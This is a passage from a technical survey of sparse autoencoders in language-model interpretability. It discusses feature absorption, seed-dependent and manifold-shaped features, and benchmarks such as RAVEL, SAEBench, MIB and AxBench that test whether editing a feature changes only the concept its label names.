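| Set the "short" feature to 0 | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only the letter | $s$ | 0 | 1 |

The first clamp changes nothing because the feature was already at zero. The second removes the letter and the word together. The edit in the last row would isolate the effect of the letter. Because $s = \sqrt 2\,a - p$, that edit requires a coefficient of −1 for the general feature, so a search that allows only non-negative coefficients cannot reach it.

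Absorption also occurs in less tidy cases. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data in which a specific property occurred only together with a more general one. When the strength of the general property varied slightly, its feature had a coefficient of about 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both properties. Setting that feature to zero would remove only about 22% of the general property. Milder absorption appeared even when the specific property occurred alone 5% of the time. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed features, because each feature it doesn't need for one concept can be used to reconstruct something else.

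### Absorption in SAEs for language models

To look for the same pattern in real models, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's activations to get a reference direction, then looked for the SAE feature closest to that direction.

In one layer-3 Gemma Scope SAE, a feature responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead. The atom of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of letter information.

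When the experimenters set the "short" feature to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. They then removed the part of the atom along the probe direction and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, so the model had been getting the letter from the "short" feature. A counterfactual search over single features would therefore attribute the answer to the word "short" without showing that only its S mattered.

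The absorption rate measures how common this is, as a fraction of the tokens whose letter the probe identifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if all the main features for its letter are inactive and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main features fire weakly or where several features share the absorbed letter.

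They also tried to change the letter the model names by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and raising the feature for another letter to its usual value. With the best SAEs, the answers changed substantially on average, but the change was complete for some tokens and absent for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness. On "short", for instance, the edit would add a D without removing the S. The edits worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 features than with dictionaries of about 65,000.

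First letters are a convenient test because everyone agrees on the right answer, but absorption has more serious consequences for a concept such as gender. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the general feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone who clamps the general feature to test whether a decision about Lily depended on her gender would see no change at that token, and might wrongly conclude that the model is unbiased.

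### Features that decompose or fail to recur

Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and found evidence that no dictionary size makes the features both complete and indivisible.

Their first method, SAE stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it mostly duplicates something already there. As a shortcut, they classify a feature as new if its atom has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", which a counterfactual search in the smaller dictionary could not identify as the cause.

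Their second method, the meta-SAE, trains another SAE to rebuild the atoms of a large SAE. The large SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE 2,304, of which about four were active per atom. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model matched the descriptions of the parts to the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the decomposition is incomplete. Still, switching off the Einstein feature probably removes several concepts at once, and that edit can't show which of them changed the model's decision.

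Even dictionaries of the same size can disagree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run.

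Features without partners had less accurate descriptions on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature.

A larger study gives a more encouraging picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappears. They compared only the atoms and let several features share a match, which is a looser test than the one Paulo and Belrose used. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The table compares three types of SAE. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%:

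| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These features tend to be rare and to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their rarity, and this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. An explanation made of stable features is therefore safer, but these effects are averages over ordinary text, so a rare feature could still have determined one particular decision.

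As a group, the unstable features cover a region of activation space that is largely the same from seed to seed, so they are not just noise. Each run seems to divide that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but not the individual features, an ambiguity much like the one in the rotation argument. The experiment shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

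### Concepts that lie on curves

Dictionaries trained with different seeds may also disagree because some concepts have no single direction to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, a temperature, a colour or a year. The activations formed curves and surfaces (manifolds) on which neighbouring points had similar meanings. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold's shape.

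An SAE could represent such a curve with a small, fixed group of features as shared axes, or give each stretch of the curve its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka, and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features covered overlapping stretches, and reconstructing a curve took far more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature for cold weather fires at one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other, so neither can be used alone to adjust temperature along the whole curve.

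An example shows how this affects a single-feature edit. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each day has an atom that points to it. Switching off the Wednesday feature moves the activation to the centre, equally far from every day. Switching on Thursday without switching off Wednesday gives a vector of length 1.80, well outside the circle. Lowering Wednesday to 0.5 and raising Thursday to 0.5 gives a length of 0.90, close to the circle. Answering "what if it had been Thursday?" therefore requires a coordinated change in two features, and a search that rewards the fewest changes will tend to choose the meaningless move to the centre instead.

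Most of the SAEs had some year features that fired on a particular last digit, and so every ten years, and others that fired on a particular decade. If those features worked perfectly, changing 1987 to 1988 would change only the last-digit features, while changing 1989 to 1990 would also change the decade features. The number of edited features would differ even though both edits move the date by one year.

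### When two explanations conflict

For the token "short" from earlier, suppose that a classifier chooses class A when the activation's component along $p$ is above 0.5. One SAE has the atoms $p$ and $s$, so clamping its feature for the letter S to zero changes the decision, but clamping its feature for "short" does not. In the other SAE, the feature for "short" has absorbed the letter, and the atoms are $p$ and $(p+s)/\sqrt 2$. Now clamping "short" changes the decision, and clamping the letter does not. Someone relying on the feature labels would therefore attribute the same decision to the letter when using the first SAE and to the word when using the second.

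Yet both experiments are correct about the activations. The first edit moves the activation by $-p$ and the second by $-(p+s)$, and the classifier responds only to the shared $-p$. The conflict comes from the feature labels, and an experimenter can settle it by comparing the two moves instead of the two lists of features. Testing $-p$ and $-s$ separately would show that only $-p$ matters. This works like the probe test on "short", but takes the reference direction from another SAE instead of from labelled data.

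Comparing the moves won't always reveal a common cause, because two moves with little in common may each be sufficient to change the decision. Wachter and colleagues expected one decision to have several counterfactuals, so the two lists don't contradict each other. It would be a mistake to present either list as the only reason for the decision, or to treat a feature's absence from a list as evidence that the model didn't use the concept. If neither part of a move changes the decision alone, the effect depends on the combination, and the explanation should name both parts.

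### What the remedies have fixed

Matryoshka SAEs have the strongest results against absorption. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features, an average of 40 of them active per token. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept a general feature for female words that still fired on "Lily", alongside a specific one for the name. Reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that absorption got worse in the other designs as dictionaries grew, but not in Matryoshka SAEs.

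The nested design can introduce the opposite error, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls hedging. The smallest dictionaries have too few features to represent every specific concept, so part of a specific concept can leak into the general feature. Clamping the general feature would then also remove some of the specific concept. In a toy model, rebalancing the losses of the nested dictionaries made hedging and absorption nearly cancel out, and a similar adjustment improved several benchmark scores on real SAEs. Nothing in the training makes the same useful features recur across runs or sparsity levels either, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

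Editing a group of features together suits concepts that have split or that lie on a curve, but the group is hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which features were active together and fitted an Ising model, a tool from physics, to estimate how strongly each feature directly makes another more or less likely to be active. Features for different stretches of one curve tend not to be active together, so strong negative links are as informative as positive ones. This method clearly separated the groups for colours, days and temperature, while comparing the directions of the atoms did not. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which represents measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

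These results show that groups can recover the shape of a concept, but not that editing the groups gives better counterfactuals. The smooth steering from Wednesday to Thursday used averages of labelled activations rather than the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping a workaround, since features that respond to several things blur the groups. Groups would also do little about absorption. To remove every trace of "starts with S", a group would have to include the features for "short" and many other words, and clamping those features would delete the words along with the letter. Leaving some out would leave traces of the letter, much as Bender and colleagues found on CelebA that removing one gender direction left redundant copies in place.

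A supervised SAE has its concepts fixed in advance, so researchers don't have to search for them. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts such as hair colour, eye colour and place. Each concept had its own block of ten coefficients, which were zero whenever the prompt didn't mention it. They then trained the remaining coefficients together with the decoder that rebuilds the prompt's representation. Swapping the blocks for brown and blond hair changed the hair correctly in all the images they inspected, more than 50, including some with combinations of concepts missing from the training prompts.

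This fixes the labels and the number of blocks to edit, at least for a concept that El Harzli and colleagues admit may be easy. Some edits also changed other parts of the image, so a block with the right name isn't necessarily disentangled. A larger limitation for explanations is that the method can find only causes that somebody put on the list, so it would not have discovered the rail tracks that DiDAE found in a train classifier. The version El Harzli and colleagues tested also has no encoder, so it can edit only prompts from its training set, although they describe how to add one.

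Statistical filtering addresses a different risk, that among thousands of features, some will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each feature, the method generates a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A regression with an L1 penalty then predicts the label from the features and their knockoffs, and a feature passes if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin. 129 features passed when the margin was set so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries.

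Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations goes too far, because a feature for courtroom scenes could be real and have nothing to do with sentiment. The guarantee also assumes that the coefficients are normally distributed, which is a rough fit for values that are often exactly zero. Above all, the test concerns the labels of the reviews, not the model's decisions. It can shorten a list of candidates for a counterfactual search, but each candidate still needs an edit to show that the model uses it. A feature that has lost some of its inputs to absorption can also pass if it still predicts the label on the rest.

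The most direct way to guard against features that depend on the seed is to check several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction. For a single explanation, an experimenter could repeat the search using SAEs with different seeds and sizes, then compare the resulting edits in activation space.

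Checking whether features recur across seeds can reveal problems that good feature descriptions hide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score highly on an automatic test, but few features recurred across seeds. Agreement between runs doesn't rule out absorption, though, because the same sparsity pressure acts on every run. ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable type in the comparison on GPT-2, but Karvonen and colleagues found that their ReLU SAEs, which they trained with an improved method, had the highest absorption of all the designs they tested. A general feature could fail to activate on the same word in several such SAEs, which would then all lead to the same wrong conclusion.

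## Tests of whether a feature edit changes one thing, and the thing its label names

Someone who explains a decision by naming one edited feature assumes that the edit changed only one concept and that the feature's label names it. Researchers have tested both assumptions on language models, mostly with facts and text properties whose correct values they already know, so that they can score an edit's side effects as well as its intended effect.

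### Scoring an edit and its side effects

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) is a dataset of entities that each have several attributes. It includes 3,552 cities, for example, with their country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. An experimenter picks the features that seem to encode one attribute, say the continent, and patches their values from a contrast input into a factual input at the last token of the city's name. If the contrast input is "Tokyo is a large city", the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". With the same patch, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

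The Cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes to the contrast entity's value. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An edit that changes nothing has an Isolation score of 100% on facts the model knows and a Cause score near 0, so the two scores average about 50%. An edit that transfers everything about Tokyo to Paris would have roughly the opposite scores and the same average. An average near 50% is therefore hard to interpret without the two separate scores.

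Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and reported each method's best layer, once on entities and once on prompt wordings that the method had not seen in training:

| What the experimenter patches | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons, chosen by their effect when patched | 52.2% | 49.8% |
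| DAS directions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS directions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a set of perpendicular directions that produce the right answers when patched. The multi-task version also trains on prompts where the answer should stay the same. DAS trains on the same kind of examples as the test, so it is an upper reference for what linear edits can achieve.

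By this average, patching SAE features was no better than leaving the activation alone. Several faults could produce such a result, and different comparisons reveal them:

| Possible fault | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The model does not represent the concepts separately | Supervised directions at the same layer also fail |
| The reconstruction leaves out relevant information | The model loses the facts when it runs on a decoded but unedited activation |
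| The dictionary mixes the concepts | The edit fails even with the best choice of features |
| The experimenter chose the wrong features | Other features from the same dictionary work better |
| The edit is too weak or too strong | The result changes with the size of the edit |
| The label is wrong | The edit has a consistent effect, but not the one the label describes |

Huang and colleagues chose the SAE features with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute from the coefficients. They chose the neurons with a method trained on the outcomes of patches, which gave the neurons an advantage. The SAE was fairly small, with 16,384 features, and the edits left out its reconstruction error. The low score could therefore come from the features themselves, the missing error or the way the features were selected.

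Some side effects of a feature edit come from the model. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If even directions trained to separate two attributes cannot change one without the other, a counterfactual explanation should name both.

An edit that changes only one attribute can also produce an implausible counterfactual. A city's country determines its continent, so Paris cannot be in both Japan and Europe. RAVEL tests whether the model stores the two facts separately, but someone who asks what the model would have said if Paris were in Japan may want the continent to change as well.

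### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* shows more clearly what goes wrong, using a smaller experiment. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) kept only 40 cities with one-token names for which the model gave the correct country and continent. Pairing each city with every city, including itself, gave 1,600 patches per attribute. They used 70% of these for training and 20% for testing.

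They chose the features with a learned mask, which has a switch $s_k$ for each feature:

$$c'_k = (1 - s_k)\,c_k + s_k\,\bar c_k$$

The switches can take intermediate values at first, and training gradually pushes them to 0 (keep the factual value) or 1 (use the contrast value). Neurons and SAE features went through the same procedure, so differences between them are less likely to come from how they were selected.

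The next table shows the results for layer 5 when the patch should change the country but not the continent. The last column gives the share of facts the model still got right when it ran on the unedited reconstruction.

| Coordinates | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Facts kept without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 97% | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| DAS | 98% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
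| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% | 88% |
| A standard ReLU SAE | 79% | 48% | 64% | 77% |
| Two end-to-end SAEs | 66% | 22% | 44% | 83–84% |

The DAS result shows that GPT-2 represents a city's country and continent in separable directions. OpenAI's SAE changed the country less often than the neurons did. Its success rate equals the share of facts that survived reconstruction, so information lost in reconstruction could explain that gap. This loss can't explain why the continent changed in almost half of the cases. Some of the successes don't show isolation, because two cities can be on the same continent.

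The end-to-end SAEs preserved most of the facts before their features were edited, but not afterward. This fits the earlier finding that a reconstruction can barely change the output yet still behave differently from the original activation after an edit.

These edits were also too large to be very useful as explanations. To change the country, the mask replaced about 65% of the active features in OpenAI's SAE and 88% of the neurons. The mask's training rewarded correct answers but did not penalize the number of features replaced, so the experiment does not show whether replacing fewer would have worked.

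### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues included RAVEL in SAEBench for Gemma-2-2B, using cities and Nobel laureates with three attributes each. They trained the mask on 7,000 examples, half rewarding a change in the target attribute and half rewarding no change in the others. This is a better way to select SAE features than the one in the original test. Supervised directions with their own mask scored 0.87.

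Karvonen and colleagues drop the reconstruction error in this test because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02, probably because the error from the "Paris" activation still contains information about Paris, which counteracts the new values. In the other tests they keep the error so that only the chosen features change.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports five runs of the test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. The scores averaged 0.706 overall and 0.676 for Cause, which implies an Isolation score of about 0.74. So the edits failed to change the intended attribute about a third of the time, and the answers about other attributes were wrong about a quarter of the time. This is much better than the result on Llama 2, but the model, SAE and attributes also differ, so we can't credit the improvement to feature selection alone.

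Among SAEs with about 65,000 features, of which 40 to 200 are active at a time, the Matryoshka design scored highest. Scores generally rose with the number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into the same feature. If so, having fewer active features shortens an explanation but makes it harder to change one concept at a time.

SAEBench has two cheaper tests of isolation, both based on SHIFT, the method that removed gender features from a profession classifier. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) automates the choice of features and measures how much of the possible improvement the removal achieves:

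$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased classifier} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

Marks and colleagues' results with human judgement would give $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ for Pythia-70M and 0.30 for Gemma-2-2B. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a set of classifiers, for example one for each of five professions. It removes the features that matter most for one profession and compares the damage to that profession's classifier with the average damage to the others.

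Chanin's audit casts serious doubt on both SCR and TPP. Chanin trained new SAEs, and their scores on both tests with 500 features removed fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that recovered those features more accurately tended to score lower on SCR when the test removed many features. TPP scores were also noisy. With 50 features removed, their standard deviation between repeated runs was 23% of their average.

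These faults weaken SAEBench's finding that, for most SAE designs, larger dictionaries do worse on SCR. RAVEL's overall score did much better. Its standard deviation was 0.2% of its average, and it was one of only seven scores out of 34 that could reliably distinguish similar Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because the test requires a real language model that has learned facts about cities and people.

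Another SAEBench test measures whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. It clamps features that are common in biology texts and rare in Wikipedia articles to strongly negative values, between −25 and −200, whenever they are active. An edit counts only if accuracy on four unrelated exam subjects stays above 99%. This limits one kind of side effect. However, the usual encoders never output negative coefficients, so the test measures how well SAEs can steer a model and provides little evidence about what happens when a feature is simply inactive.

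### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL concerns stored facts, but a decision can also depend on intermediate steps of a computation, and a counterfactual explanation might name one of them. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes tests of such steps. The researchers write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, change one variable in it, and check whether patching the matching features makes the model give the same answer as the changed algorithm.

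For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a 1 from the units to the tens, but for the contrast input, 30 + 47, it carries nothing. Changing only the carry should turn the answer from 42 into 32, which neither input produces without the edit. This makes the test quite strict, since replacing the whole activation would tend to produce the contrast input's answer, 77.

A multiple-choice test separates the position of the right answer from its letter. Suppose the right answer is D, in fourth place, in the factual question and Q, in second place, in the contrast question. Patching the position should produce B, the second letter of the factual question, while patching the letter should produce Q.

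Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, later used the benchmark for an open competition, with the country, continent and language questions from RAVEL added. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes at each method's best layer:

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma 2 2B | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
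| Country | Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| Language | Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Answer position | Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Answer position | Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Carry | Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 43 | 44 | 35 |
| Carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

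The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. Their features scored one point higher than neurons in three of the ten rows and lower in the other seven, sometimes by a wide margin. For the position of the answer, even replacing the whole activation worked better than using the SAE features.

The neurons and SAE features were both selected using learned masks, trained on 100,000 examples for RAVEL but only 110 for the multiple-choice task. A poor choice of features is therefore unlikely to explain the RAVEL results. An SAE has many more features than the model has neurons, so its mask has many more values to learn from the same examples. With only 110 examples, poor feature selection may explain part of the large gap on the multiple-choice task.

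In the carry results for Gemma, all methods did badly, and DAS did worse than both neurons and SAE features. The model may not add numbers the way the researchers assumed, in which case the low scores are evidence against the proposed algorithm more than against any set of coordinates.

One team entered two new methods for finding such variables in the 2025 competition. Both extend DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. On Llama, they raised the best scores for continent, country and language to 89, 79 and 79, well above the SAE results. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function could learn to compute the variable on its own, even if the model does not use it. The new scores are therefore a less certain upper reference than ordinary DAS scores.

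These are among the tests on language models that come closest to a counterfactual explanation. The replacement values come from a real input, the outcome is a definite answer, and the researchers know what should stay the same. However, the tests don't include a search for the smallest sufficient edit.

### When the concepts are correlated

Concepts in ordinary text tend to occur together, so an SAE could learn to merge them. To study this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could then control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, and they trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

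The first scores only observe the features. One finds the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. Supervised classifiers did clearly better than SAEs on this score. Most methods got worse only after the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5. More detailed scores showed that a feature usually responded to just one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Adding features helped classifiers much less only once they had at least ten.

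If each feature responds to one concept, we might expect editing it to change only that concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this by setting a feature to five times its largest value in the training data, while keeping the reconstruction error. They chose the feature by its estimated effect on a classifier in the last layer, because earlier research had found that features detecting a concept in the input differ from those controlling it in the output.

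Let $\Delta_{i\to j}$ be the change in concept $j$, according to the last-layer classifier, when the experimenters edit the feature for concept $i$. The selectivity of that feature is

$$\frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{i\to j}|}$$

where the sum covers the unrelated concepts. It leaves out other values of the same concept, since more positive sentiment should mean less negative sentiment. A second score, independence, compares the intended effect with the effects that other concepts' features have on concept $i$.

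Average selectivity was low in both models, whether the correlation in the training data was weak (0.1) or strong (0.9):

| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, although each side effect can still be smaller than the intended one. A few features did much better, with the best reaching 1.21 in Gemma and 2.74 in Pythia.

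Stronger correlations in the training data did not make the edits consistently less selective, so correlated text is probably not the main cause of the side effects. The size of the edit may contribute, since five times the maximum is far beyond a feature's observed range. The result is a strong reason for caution about steering. For counterfactuals that keep coefficients in their normal range, it means that observing which concept a feature responds to is not enough to establish that editing the feature changes only that concept, but we can't infer how large the side effects would be.

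Mueller, Lee and colleagues also edited two features together and found that the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The sums predicted 93–100% of the variance in the combined effects. Effects can add up this way even when the features are not isolated. Suppose two features have perpendicular atoms, $(1, 0)$ for sentiment and $(0, 1)$ for tense, and a classifier measures sentiment with the weights $(1,\ 0.5)$. Raising both coefficients by 2 changes the sentiment score by $2 + 1 = 3$. The effects add exactly, but the tense feature contributes a third of the change.

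Additive effects would still help a counterfactual search, because the search could predict the effect of a pair of edits from the two single edits instead of testing every pair. It is less clear whether effects also add in real decisions, because the experiment used simple sentences and measured classifier scores. Those scores can add up smoothly even when the final answer changes only after they pass a threshold.

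### Does the label describe the cause or the effect?

An edit that changes only one thing still gives a wrong explanation if the feature is mislabeled. Features usually get their labels from the text on which they fire. SAEBench tests a label by giving it to a language model along with 14 pieces of text, four on which the feature fires and ten chosen at random, and having the model predict which ones activate the feature. A model that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time (10 out of 14), because most features rarely fire on random text. The Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested scored 84%, only about 13 percentage points higher.

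Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features of an untrained GPT-2 model can also get descriptions that score highly. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-1B. Descriptions of the untrained model's features scored only slightly lower than those of the trained model's features, but the untrained model's features were much worse at identifying named concepts such as a text's language or a person's profession.

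An edit tests whether changing a feature changes the output as its label describes. In *AXBENCH* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs on a large scale with other methods of making such changes. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, another language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept, for less than one cent.

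The test takes ordinary instructions and tries to make the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\frac12 + \frac12 + 1} = 1.5$$

while a zero in any of them gives zero overall. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the strength of the edit and the other half to evaluate it, so a badly chosen strength is a less likely explanation for a poor result.

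Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, a very simple method that subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it, then adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. ReFT-r1 came closest to prompting and finetuning among the methods that edit activations. This new method learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept.

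The second part of the test was to recognise the concept in new texts. Some were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense. Again, difference-in-means was among the best methods and SAEs were not competitive.

An SAE feature can have a clear meaning and still get a low rating on AxBench if its label is wrong. AxBench took its concepts from the existing labels of Gemma Scope features. The supervised methods were trained on texts written to match those labels, while the SAE had to use the original feature. If a feature labelled "coffee" responds to all kinds of beans, as in the example from Bhalla and colleagues, the supervised method learns to add coffee to the text, while the SAE feature adds beans more generally. The judge would then give the SAE a low rating even if the feature had a consistent effect.

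A correct label can lead to the same result if it describes only when the feature fires. A feature that detects mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge may not be the one that makes the model write about it. The dictionary may still contain a suitable feature, but someone choosing by label would pick the wrong one. AxBench compares complete methods, including the labels people would use in practice, so its overall ranking does not show whether a poor result comes from the dictionary, the labelling or the selection of features.

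The reverse also happens: some of the effective edits by Makelov and colleagues and by DiDAE used features without a reliable label.

Like the steering tests by Bhalla and colleagues, AxBench is limited as a test of counterfactual explanation because its judge does not check whether the edit left the rest of the answer unchanged. Prompting, the winning method, also does not show which part of the model's internal state led to the original answer.

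The comparison gives a strong reason to use supervised directions when someone already suspects a concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues recommend the same, based on their own results. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Once its features suggest a concept, a direction trained on labelled examples of that concept can check the feature's label. If moving along that direction changes the same decision as editing the feature, the label is more credible than if it rests only on the texts that activate the feature.

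RAVEL's approach can also be used to check a single explanation. Suppose a language model judges from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary, and lowering a feature labelled "gender" changes its answer. The experimenter can apply the same edit while asking the model about the person's gender, occupation, age and city. If the answer about gender stays the same, the label is doubtful or the model has another copy of the information. If the answer about occupation also changes, the edit cannot show that gender alone changed the salary answer.
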